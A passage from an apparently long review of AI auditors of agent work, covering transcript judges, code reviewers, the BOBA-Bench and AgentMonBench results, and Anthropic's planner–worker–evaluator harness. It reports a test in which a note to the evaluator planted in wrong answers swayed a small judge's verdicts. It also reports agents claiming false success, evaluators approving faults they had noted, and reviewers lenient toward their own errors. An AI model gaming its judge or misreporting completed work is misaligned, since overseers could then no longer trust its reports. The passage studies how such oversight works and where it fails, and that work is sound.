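A team with new tasks should still expect recall below 72%. The classifier's results when it flagged 5%, 10% and 20% of runs fit an AUROC of about 0.91, so they probably also come from tasks it was trained on.

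At the 10% rate, half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The classifiers also depend heavily on the vocabulary of their domain. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC dropped to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83, but a more complex classifier built from decision trees fell close to chance. A classifier trained on runs by 2024 models scored 0.73 on runs by the newer models.

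The labelled examples usually come from checks that read the database directly. A team that can run such a check on every task doesn't need to guess from the wording, so the classifier is more useful to a team that can check only a sample. Its score doesn't identify which action failed, so a team can use it to select runs for inspection but not to give a worker the feedback needed to repair them.

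### Newer judges

The strongest judge in Advani's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was several generations old by the autumn of 2026. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. On JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, GPT-5.6 was right on 93.1% of pairs when it could reason first and 84.4% when it could not. Opus 5.5 with reasoning was right on 94.7%. These results don't show how much judges have improved at catching false success, because choosing between two answers is a different task from judging a whole run.

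A transcript can also contain text meant to influence the judge, written by the worker or copied from a web page. Subramanian tested this by ending the wrong answer in a pair with a note to the evaluator. The note reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts by the GPT-5.6 and Claude judges, but 77.3% of Qwen3.5-4B's, a small model that would be much cheaper to run on every transcript.

### Organising the evidence

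A judge can be more accurate when it has more than a transcript. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges with tools and access to the environment had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, 0.13 higher than judges without them. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the state of desktop applications matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge matched them on 95.

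More material also means more to search through. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, therefore arrange the evidence before the auditor reads it. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, works in three steps and makes no model calls to build the graph:

1. A program divides the material into small pieces and records where each came from. A piece can be a statement in the code, a paragraph of the worker's reply, or a tool call together with its result.
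2. It groups the pieces that belong to one activity. In a transcript, a group joins the user's demand, the worker's actions and the worker's response. In code, it joins a condition, the operations and their result.
3. It links related groups, for example where one function calls another, and presents them next to the matching parts of the task description.

The auditor then looks for decisions by the worker that the user should confirm. This is broader than checking a worker's claim to have finished a task, since the worker can finish and still make a choice the user would reject. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark for finding such decisions, AgentMonBench, with three parts of 100 examples each.

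- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a software project's description, 484 in all. The auditor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened description no longer covers, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** makes five changes to each project that contradict its description but pass its existing tests. One example replaces an exact-match score with a similarity score. For each change, a special test passes on the original code and fails on the altered code.
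- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the worker had done. The auditor receives the session up to that point and has to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it.

Only FeedbackTrace compares the method with an auditor that reads a raw transcript. In the other two parts, the baseline auditor could already search and open the project's files. The experiments therefore measure how much arranging the evidence helps, but not how much an auditor gains from having file access as well as a transcript.

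On FeedbackTrace, all eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in more sessions when they had the graph. The average share of such sessions rose from 50.5% to 56.4%, with gains of 3 to 12 percentage points. On SilentSwap, the graph helped every model locate the changed code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changes rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining them stayed at 0.60.

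Those tests always contain something to find, so they don't measure false alarms. Sun and colleagues also gave three of the models 50 sessions with a decision worth reporting and 50 without one. The raw transcripts helped little, as measured by Youden's J, calculated here from their published rates.

| Auditor and input | Recall | False-alarm rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw transcript | 90% | 88% | 0.02 |
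| GPT-5.6 Luna, graph | 94% | 84% | 0.10 |
| Kimi K3, raw transcript | 50% | 40% | 0.10 |
| Kimi K3, graph | 58% | 30% | 0.28 |
| GLM-5.3, raw transcript | 46% | 36% | 0.10 |
| GLM-5.3, graph | 54% | 16% | 0.38 |

With so few sessions, none of the raw-transcript results is clearly better than guessing. Advani found something similar with older judges on a different task. The graph made Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 more selective, but Luna still raised an alarm on most sessions that didn't need one. All three models ran with reasoning off or set to low, so these results may understate what they can do.

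Sun and colleagues also built the method into Codex so that it reviews its own work. In one task, Codex had to speed up an experiment pipeline and verify it with a live call to an outside service. The checks passed, and without the review Codex reported that the service worked. With the review, it traced the response to a stored result, found that it had made no live requests, and reported the connection as unverified. In another task, the review led Codex to trace an apparent improvement in accuracy to training examples derived from the validation data, and it kept the original model. The review exposed a problem in all five tasks, but the researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without. They had also built every task around a known problem, so the results don't measure how often the review would interrupt sound work.

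Long transcripts were harder to audit. For three models that read the raw transcripts, the share of sessions with at least one correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. Using the graph raised the share in the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

But length and missing material don't explain most of the remaining errors. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of the same three models with the graph and checked whether the auditor had received the relevant evidence. Based on the scores from one of the two models that graded the answers, the auditor had received it in 74% to 81% of the failures on SpecGAP and 69% to 77% of the location failures on SilentSwap. On FeedbackTrace, the auditors failed to identify the decision fully in 55 to 59 of the 100 sessions, although they had received the evidence in all of those cases.

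## Auditors that review finished code

A reviewer of finished code can run the work, which a transcript judge cannot do. It can open the files, write a test and try a risky case without relying on the worker's account. The most detailed evidence on whether this helps comes from BOBA-Bench, a benchmark that Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon present in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They measured how much damage missed mistakes do, how well other models catch them, and how much a worker repairs after receiving feedback that it has failed.

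### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta divided the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Each request corresponds to a change the developers once made. A language model wrote each request's specification from the tests the developers added with the change. The agent receives one request at a time, each in a new conversation, and works on the code it left after the previous request. It can run the code and write its own tests, and it submits when it considers the request done.

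After each submission, a separate program runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent isn't shown the results, and it gets the next request even if the code is broken. A chain counts as complete if, after the twentieth request, the code passes every hidden test, so an agent can make a mistake and still complete the chain by fixing it before then.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. They completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. In about 40% of attempts, the agent got all 20 requests right the first time and never broke anything that had worked.

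The failures counted as false successes because the agents had submitted the work as complete. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but this hardly helped. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests for the request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

In 38.5% of the chains that failed, the code at the first failure passed every test for the new request and failed only older tests. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators, short labels placed above a function, to a library for command-line programs. Each could register a function as a command on its own, and the next request was to make them work together. The agent saw in the project's history that the decorators were new, concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote two of them so that they no longer worked alone. The change passed the new test but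 failed two from the previous request. An auditor that checked only the new request would have accepted it.

### Where the 95% comes from

In their abstract, Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% of chains with the 95% of requests that agents complete "one at a time". They don't show how they calculated the 95%. The closest match is the ten models' average success rate of 94.5% in an experiment where agents attempted single requests on top of the developers' own code. For each model, that experiment left out 40 to 64 of the 140 repositories because the model never produced a fully correct version of the earlier requests there. Those repositories were probably harder, so 95% may be too high for the whole benchmark.

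Within the chains, agents completed only 66% to 84% of requests. The rate is low partly because a request counts as completed only if earlier failures have also been fixed. One unrepaired mistake can therefore make many later requests count as failed. Agents introduced a new failure in only 8.6% of requests.

The drop from 95% to 51% doesn't by itself show that mistakes lead to more mistakes. An agent that succeeded at each request with a probability of 95%, regardless of what came before, would get through all 20 without a failure in

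$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

of chains. That is slightly below the 40% that the agents achieved. Even a perfectly steady failure rate would therefore produce a large drop, and evidence that mistakes spread has to come from a more controlled comparison.

### The cost of an unnoticed mistake

Agent-written code is nearly as good a base for further work as human code, provided that it is correct. Cuadron and Gupta tested whether difficulty building on agents' code could explain the failures. They had agents implement the earlier requests, retrying until the code passed the hidden tests, and then attempt the next request. Across eleven models, the success rate on that next request was on average 1 percentage point lower than when agents started from the developers' code, and the largest drop was 3.6 points.

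The researchers then had five models continue after an unnoticed failure and counted only failures of the next request's own tests. The failure rate averaged 27%, compared with 9% after verified work. Part of this difference arises because the requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. To account for this, the researchers reran the same requests for three models, starting from the developers' code.

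| Model | Failed on developers' code | Failed after an unnoticed mistake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 points |

The result for Fable 5 is uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect, but the other two clearly show that building on a mistake causes further failures. For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, though, the harder requests account for a good part of the original gap.

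Agents also rarely fixed a mistake that nobody pointed out. Of the tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% later passed again. An auditor that catches a mistake early can therefore prevent some later failures.

### Ten models as reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta next tested whether the same ten models could do this auditing. Each model judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Every wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt, so a reviewer could not do well just by recognising a difficult request or a weak model.

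The reviewer worked in a fresh copy of the project and did not know who had written the code. It could read the files, run the code, and write and run its own tests, but it could not see the hidden tests. It was limited to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of tool use. It then accepted the implementation, rejected it or abstained. The paper does not include the reviewer's instructions, so it is unclear whether they contained the specifications of earlier requests. This matters because the only fault in some of the wrong implementations was that they broke earlier behaviour.

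| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
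| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted nearly everything. The three GPT models rejected much more, but rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code. Reviews without a decision count as errors in the J values here, which lowers the scores of the two GLM models.

Even the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, would be a weak auditor in these chains. At the observed rate of new failures, about 86 of every 1,000 submissions would be wrong. Opus 5.5 would catch about 20 of them but also reject about 71 correct submissions, so 22% of the submissions it rejected would actually be wrong.

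Being able to run code made little difference because the reviewers wrote poor tests. Reviewers ran a working set of tests in 94% to 98% of reviews, but those tests rejected the wrong implementation and accepted its correct counterpart in only 2% to 13% of pairs. In a related experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and only 30% to 56% of their test suites accepted the developers' correct code. A reviewer that misunderstands the required behaviour will write tests that repeat the misunderstanding.

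The GPT reviewers also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. They rejected fewer of their own correct implementations too, so the main difference was that they were more lenient with their own work.

### Whether the hidden tests were fair

Reviewers would also score badly if the hidden tests demanded behaviour that the specifications did not mention. Models wrote the specifications and checked them against the tests, with no human review before the results came out. In a separate analysis of 4,787 failed requests from the main runs, two model judges attributed 795 (17%) to tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

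The effect of such errors on J is easy to estimate. If a share $s$ of the supposedly wrong implementations is indistinguishable from correct code, then

$$J_{\text{observed}} = (1-s)\,J_{\text{real}}.$$

With $s$ at 17%, the real J of Opus 5.5 would be about 0.18 instead of 0.15. Another 24% of the failed requests broke only earlier behaviour. If reviewers could not detect these failures either, and the review sample had the same mix, the real J would be about 0.26, which is better than the published result but still poor.

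Most requests also appear to have been fair, because another model, or another attempt by the same model, passed 96% of the failed requests when it started from correct code.

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and many of its projects are small, with a median of 420 lines of Python at the start of their first chain. Its fixed tests also do not measure readability, untested behaviour or whatever else the developers wanted. The review result therefore applies to reviews in which a model must work out from a written request exactly how the code should behave, without a trusted test. A reviewer might do better at finding security holes or confusing code, which the benchmark does not test.

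### Telling the worker that it failed

Cuadron and Gupta used the hidden tests as the auditor to measure how much accurate feedback would help. If any hidden tests failed after a request, the agent was told that external verification had failed, but not what the mistake was, and had one chance to repair the code before the next request. It made the repair in a new conversation that contained the original specification but no record of how it had written the code. It had no chance to repair failures after the last request.

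This raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. Gains ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points and were clearly above zero for seven of the ten models. GLM-5.3 gained the most, rising from 46% to 69%, while GPT-5.6 rose from 46% to 47%. The auditor in this experiment caught every failing test and raised no false alarms, so a model reviewer that gave equally vague feedback would probably raise completion less.

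The repairs also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke working behaviour at some point. The increase was 3 to 9 points, but it was clear for only four models. An agent that starts without its earlier conversation has to rediscover how the code works before repairing it.

The agent repaired more failures when the feedback was more specific. The researchers compared a single bare message, repeated messages after each failed repair, and a single message that named the failing tests. The table shows the share of failures the agent repaired.

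| Worker | One bare message | Repeated message | Failing tests named once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, same conversation | 30.0% | 53.9% after eight rounds | 46.4% |
| Kimi K3, same conversation | 29.5% | 58.7% after eight rounds | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | 16.8% | 28.8% after four rounds | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1, new conversation | 12.6% | 14.4% after four rounds | 37.1% |

In the original conversation, naming the tests once achieved about as much as three or four rounds of the bare message. In a new conversation, even four rounds achieved much less than naming the tests once. The name of a test often indicates which feature is broken. An agent told only that something is wrong has to search for a mistake it has already overlooked once.

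Naming the tests also led the agents to change more code and to break working tests more often. For both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, about 12% of these repair rounds broke a test that had passed before, compared with 7% and 5%, respectively, of rounds after a bare message.

### Rejecting correct work

Real auditors also raise false alarms. Cuadron and Gupta simulated these false alarms by rejecting a fixed share of correct submissions at random, while still reporting every real failure. They ran the simulation on 100 chains with two models that stayed in one conversation throughout. Each figure is the share of chains completed.

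| Worker | No auditor | No false alarms | 10% of correct work rejected | 50% of correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |

A false alarm rate of 10% reduced the benefit only slightly, while a rate of 50% removed most of it. With 100 chains, a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

After a false alarm, the agents almost always changed code that had been correct. GPT-5.6 resubmitted the same code 1.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0.7%. The changed code still passed in about 97% of cases, so the false alarms mostly wasted effort. When the false-alarm rate was 50%, about a third of all model calls went into repairing correct code.

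False alarms did more harm when the repair started in a new conversation. Among the five models with complete results at the 10% false-alarm rate, between 3.5% and 11.4% of the needless repairs broke a passing test. Opus 5.5 completed 69% of chains without an auditor and 76% with accurate feedback. Its completion rate fell to 71% when the auditor rejected 10% of the correct work, and to 67% when it rejected half.

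These simulated auditors caught every failure, so they were much better than the model reviewers. The GPT-6 Astra reviewer rejected 58% of correct implementations and missed 40% of incorrect ones. A loop with that reviewer would have more false alarms than the simulation's worst case and would also leave many failures unreported. The reviewer's written explanations might help the worker more than the bare message did, but explanations of nonexistent faults could mislead the worker. The experiment did not connect the reviewers to the repair step, so the combined effect is unknown.

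### Better evidence for the reviewer

Other work also suggests that a reviewer's success depends mainly on the quality of the tests it can consult. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers that were mostly smaller or older models than the agents they judged. The agents had to resolve issues (bug reports and feature requests) in open-source projects. Of the 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 in the main set, 101 failed the official tests, and 76 of those left out something the issue required.

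Such omissions are hard to see in a patch, the list of changes to the code. One issue concerned whether Django, a framework for building websites, should reject values other than true and false in a certain database query. The agent added a check that the value was `True` or `False`, along with a test. The check looks right but still lets the number 1 through, because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. Reviewing only the patch, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model accepted all nine omissions in a small development set, and GPT-4.1 caught 27%.

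Giving reviewers a summary of the requirements and possible omissions mostly made them stricter. With this summary, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches in the development set, but also 86% of the acceptable ones. When Guo and colleagues showed the reviewers the official test results, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B classified all 122 remaining patches correctly. This task is easy because the same tests determine which patches count as correct, but it does show that older models can use a reliable result when they have one.

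In practice a reviewer has no official tests, so the researchers also built a version that generates its own. It keeps a generated test only if the test fails on the original code because the requested behaviour is missing, and then runs it on the patched code. It also looks for errors that a program can find without running the code. A model reviewer decides the cases that these checks leave open. On patches by GPT-5.4, the system rejected 76% of the defective patches and 66% of the acceptable ones. For Gemini, the figures were 80% and 67%. J was therefore 0.10 and 0.13, about the same as for the best reviewer in BOBA-Bench, though the tasks and models differed. Most of the false rejections came from the model reviewer.

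Reviewers that don't run code can also benefit from strong evidence. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), a model that reads the official tests and a correct reference patch can often predict whether another patch would pass. It still makes errors, such as guessing what an outside library does from the names of its functions. These predictions could replace test runs on tasks whose solution is already known, for example when training a model, but a developer with a new request has no reference patch.

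Asking an auditor for feedback along with a verdict may distort the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models judging code against requirements, without running tests, tend to reject correct code, and that biases arise when the prompt also asks for explanations and fixes. Since a review loop needs those explanations as feedback, one option is to ask for the verdict first and for an explanation only after a rejection.

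### Training the reviewer

Several research groups have trained models to judge patches. According to *Dockerless* (2026), many of these models work from a fixed prompt and never look at the rest of the project, whereas the *Dockerless* verifier explores the project with tools before it decides. That access is useful but probably not enough, since the BOBA-Bench reviewers had it too and still did badly.

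A more promising approach is to train the auditor to write better tests. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes a test for an issue and another repairs the code. The system fixes the test before the repair begins, so the repairing agent can't alter it to get a pass. The experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 issues from open-source projects with hidden tests. With the same repair agent throughout, the share of issues resolved depended on who wrote the tests:

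| Source of the tests | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% |
| Untrained Qwen agent | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3% |

The loop was useful with better tests, but weak tests made it worse than having no loop. This is direct evidence about the final result as well as detection. After training, the Qwen agent's success rate at writing tests that distinguish the original code from a correct fix rose from 22.2% to 62.2%.

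When both agents were trained, they resolved 72.6% of issues, 11.4 points more than the original system without tests. The repair agent had also learned to solve issues directly, so the gain isn't entirely due to better tests. Cuadron and Gupta note that an OpenAI audit found defects in more than 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. This makes the absolute scores less reliable, but all three results in the table come from the same tasks.

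An auditor can also help by choosing among several finished solutions instead of sending feedback. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), three different models each attempted the SWE-bench Verified issues, and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked one solution per issue. The three models resolved 76.1% of issues on average, and the selected solutions resolved 78.2%. Perfect selection would have resolved 84.4%, so the auditor achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over the average. The best single model resolved 76.8%. The auditor's gain over that model was 1.4 points, or about seven issues, and required running all three models. Selection avoids the damage that a mistaken repair can do, but the auditor can still choose a wrong solution over a correct one.

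## Auditors that operate the finished product

An application can look finished and pass its unit tests, yet do nothing when someone presses a key. An evaluator that uses the application can see directly whether a button works, whereas the reviewers of finished code, who performed close to chance, had to write tests that would reveal a fault. *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, describes such an evaluator in detail. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and controls what happens next.

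### The contract and the test

The harness has a planner, a worker (which Rajasekaran calls the generator) and an evaluator. In the first version, all three ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and built an application in sprints, with the worker handling one feature at a time.

1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out technical detail, because an early technical mistake would carry over into everything built later.
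2. Before each sprint, the worker proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a contract that defines "done".
3. The worker writes the code, checks it and hands it over.
4. The evaluator clicks through the running application with Playwright. It tests the interface, the API (the addresses through which other programs use the application) and the contents of the database.
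5. It grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion has a minimum score, and the sprint fails if any one falls below it. The worker then gets a description of the faults and tries again.

The contract is necessary because the planner's specification is deliberately general. A test can check that "the Delete key removes a selected object", but it can't check "a level editor". The contract's conditions resemble postconditions, but are written in ordinary language and checked by a model. In a later talk, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, two other Anthropic engineers, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), say that the evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases during the negotiation. The contract omits any condition that neither agent thinks of, so a sprint can meet every agreed condition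 and still disappoint the user.

### Faults caught and missed

The first test was a request for a program for making retro video games. The planner turned it into 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. Rajasekaran gives three examples of what the evaluator found:

| Condition in the contract | Finding |
|---|---|
| Dragging the mouse fills a rectangle with tiles | The tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag |
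| The user can delete an entity's starting point | The Delete key required two values to be set, but a click set only one |
| Other programs can reorder animation frames | The server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

For the Delete key fault, the evaluator named the faulty line and proposed a corrected condition. That feedback is much more useful than the bare failure message in the BOBA experiments. The fault in reordering frames had also passed the unit tests, according to Prabaker and Wilson.

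In a later test, the task was to build a music production program that runs in a browser. After the first build, the evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. After the second, it found that the recording button switched on and off but captured no sound from the microphone, which a screenshot would not have revealed. Rajasekaran does not report whether the third build fixed the recording button.

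The evaluator also missed faults. The game maker still had small layout flaws, awkward interactions, and bugs in deeply nested features that the evaluator had not tried. When Rajasekaran played the finished game, the character overlapped a platform after a jump, and a wall too high to clear blocked the way. In the music program, the evaluator could operate the controls but could not hear the result, and Prabaker and Wilson report that the music was poor. The article has no count of missed faults or false alarms, so the evaluator's recall and false-alarm rate are unknown.

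### Tuning the evaluator

In early runs, Rajasekaran watched the evaluator identify real faults, decide they were unimportant and approve the work, even though the evidence was in its own notes. Prabaker and Wilson similarly recall early evaluators that found bugs but postponed them instead of requiring a repair. Separately, Rajasekaran's evaluator tested superficially and often missed less obvious bugs.

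Rajasekaran corrected this by hand, reading the evaluator's logs for decisions that differed from a human's judgement and changing the prompt to address them. It took several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable. Because no test can settle whether a visual design is good, Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator example designs with detailed scores. Separating the evaluator from the worker did not remove the evaluator's leniency, but Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make a worker critical of its own output.

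Prabaker and Wilson recommend reading the whole log, since a summary can leave out the observation that made a wrong action look sensible. They tried giving the evaluator the worker's log but decided against it, because the worker's mistaken confidence could influence the verdict. This fits Advani's finding that transcript judges often trusted confident closing messages. Prabaker and Wilson's evaluator instead gets a structured handover and reports the defect, leaving the worker to find the cause.

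This tuning matches the evaluator to one person's judgement, so it can't correct for faults that the person also overlooks. A better test would have that person grade new applications without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, then compare the grades with the verdicts. Neither account reports such a test. Prabaker and Wilson say that scores from their detailed grading criteria help track progress within one product but are not very comparable between products.

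### What the evaluator costs

For the game maker, a single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200.

The music program was cheaper to build, although it was a different task. Rajasekaran had switched to Opus 4.6, removed the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of each complete build. *Harness design for long-running application development* breaks down the cost:

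| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The two repair builds that followed the evaluator's findings cost another $42.77, bringing the combined share to 43%. Acting on a false alarm could therefore cost much more than the evaluation that raised it.

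### How the worker's ability changes the value

Rajasekaran concluded that the evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the worker can do reliably alone. With Opus 4.5, the applications were at the edge of the worker's ability, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could do more without help, so the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the model now handled well, but it still helped with the parts that remained difficult.

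The reasoning follows from the rarity of failures. If a check costs $c$, a share $p$ of builds is faulty and the evaluator catches a share $r$ of those, then the average cost of catching one faulty build is

$$\frac{c}{p\,r}.$$

If a check costs $3.50 and catches 70% of faulty builds, the checking cost per faulty build caught is $10 when half the builds are faulty and $100 when one in twenty is. Precision also falls as faults become rarer, so more of the repair money goes to builds that have no fault.

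The evidence that the edge moved between the two models is weaker, because Rajasekaran did not run both on the same application with the same evaluation schedule. Opus 4.5 built the game maker with a check after each sprint, and Opus 4.6 built the music program with checks only at the end. The evaluator still found that several core features of the music program were missing. The claim that the evaluator was unnecessary on easier tasks is Rajasekaran's judgement, without published figures. If it is correct, developers need to test again whether the evaluator is useful with each new model.

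### What the game-maker comparison leaves open

In the game maker built by the single agent, the game characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to any key. In the harness version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play. This is good evidence that the harness produced a better application on that occasion, but weak evidence about the evaluator.

Each system was run once, and the person who judged the results had built the harness and knew which application came from it. The harness added the planner, sprints, contracts and design instructions along with the evaluator. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that such a comparison can't isolate the effect of a single part, because an ablation must remove one component and hold the rest fixed. The two agents also built to different specifications, because the planner had expanded the request for only one of them.

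The budgets also differed. For $200, a developer could have run the single agent about 22 times and kept the best result, or told it repeatedly to test the game and fix what was broken. Without either comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from criticism and how much from extra work.

An earlier experiment on web page design suggests another explanation. Both the worker and the evaluator had the grading criteria in their prompts, and the worker's first drafts were better than drafts made without such a prompt. The evaluator had not yet given feedback on those first drafts, so the criteria alone probably accounted for some of the improvement. Later drafts were generally better, but Rajasekaran sometimes preferred one from the middle of a run to the last one.

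To simplify the harness, Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. Without the planner, the worker built applications with fewer features. The article includes no result for a run without the evaluator.

Anthropic later released a product with a similar loop, in which a separate grader tells an agent what to change. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that the loop raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. That pattern agrees with Rajasekaran's account. However, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* reports a gain of the same size from internal tests of structured file generation, which doesn't require anyone to operate an application.

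### Controlled tests

*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more informative experiment. Agents built 20 web applications, chosen at random from a benchmark, with and without an auditor that operates the result. All the agents building applications received the same written acceptance tests. In the runs with an auditor, a tester model read the elements on the live page, chose an action and observed the effect, repeating these steps until it could give a verdict. It then reported the steps it had completed, where the test failed and what it had seen.

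The researchers organised the loop in three ways. In two of them, the system enforced testing, either after each feature or after the whole application was built, with up to five rounds of testing in either case. In the third, the worker decided when to test. The table shows the final score, which is the share of acceptance tests passed, with half credit for partial success.

| Worker | Tester | No loop | After each feature | Whole application | Worker decides |
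|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax-M3 | 65.1% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

The loop raised Sonnet's score by 15.5 to 23.7 points. Qwen showed no reliable gain when it tested its own work, and two of its three scores fell. Replacing only the tester with Sonnet produced gains of 6.8 to 9.4 points, but only the gain with worker-controlled testing was significant at the 5% level.

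Qwen's own tester often failed to operate the page and reported the problem as a fault in the application. In one case, it made the same mistake in all five rounds. It marked 56% of its tests as failures, compared with 21% for Sonnet. In the runs that tested each feature in turn, the worker abandoned 49% of features with Qwen's feedback and 12% with Sonnet's.

Qwen used more additional tokens (units of text that the model reads or writes) with its own tester than with Sonnet's in all three versions of the loop, yet it improved less. This suggests that the quality of the criticism mattered, not just the amount of extra work. However, the experiment did not include a run without a tester on the same budget, so some of the gain could come from additional attempts.

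The final scores may overstate the loop's benefit, because the same tests were used for repair and grading. The result shows that workers can meet known requirements more often when an auditor operates the product, but not that they meet requirements missing from the tests. Sonnet was also the final grader, so a Sonnet tester could make the same mistakes as the grader. This is less of a concern for MiniMax's gains of 15.8 to 22.3 points, because its tester was a different model from the grader.

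In a separate test, Liang and colleagues ran their testing agent on ten small applications and a deliberately broken copy of each. It rejected the broken copies in all 20 checks, but it also rejected the correct ones in 5 of 20, for a Youden's J of 0.75. Three of the false alarms occurred because the agent looked for a button under the wrong name, and the other two because it was too strict about small differences, such as the wording of a message. The faults were obvious, such as a calculator that subtracted when asked to add, so the agent would probably catch a smaller share of subtler ones.

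Repairs sometimes damaged working features. When Sonnet tested and repaired the whole application at once, the score fell between consecutive rounds in 7 of the 20 applications, and with MiniMax it fell in 14. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the best version instead of the last.

The results give limited support to the idea that evaluators help less when the worker does well alone. With Sonnet as the tester, the Sonnet worker started lower than the Qwen worker and gained more. But Qwen scores lower on general measures of coding ability, so it may have gained less because it was worse at making repairs.

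A larger ablation found a smaller effect. In *Coding with Eyes*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash build 984 desktop applications from screenshots and written instructions. Scripts then clicked and typed in the finished programs to check whether they met every condition. A single model call solved 21.7% of the tasks, and a planner and repair agent that used only text solved 24.8%. Adding an agent that operated the interface raised this to 28.3%, which was about half of the total improvement, or about 34 more applications. It also raised the average cost per task from 14 to 21 cents.

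The paper's colour and click scores for a version without bug screenshots match, to two decimal places, those reported for another system, Cursor CLI, in a separate comparison, although the two systems' overall success rates differ. This looks like a copying error, so these scores need caution.

*NORA* (2026) tested the effect of having a separate evaluator in a system that does research with geographic data. Removing the evaluator led to overconfident assessments and one of the largest drops in quality among the parts tested. This supports having a separate auditor, but it doesn't show whether the auditor needs to operate the product.

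### A comparable harness

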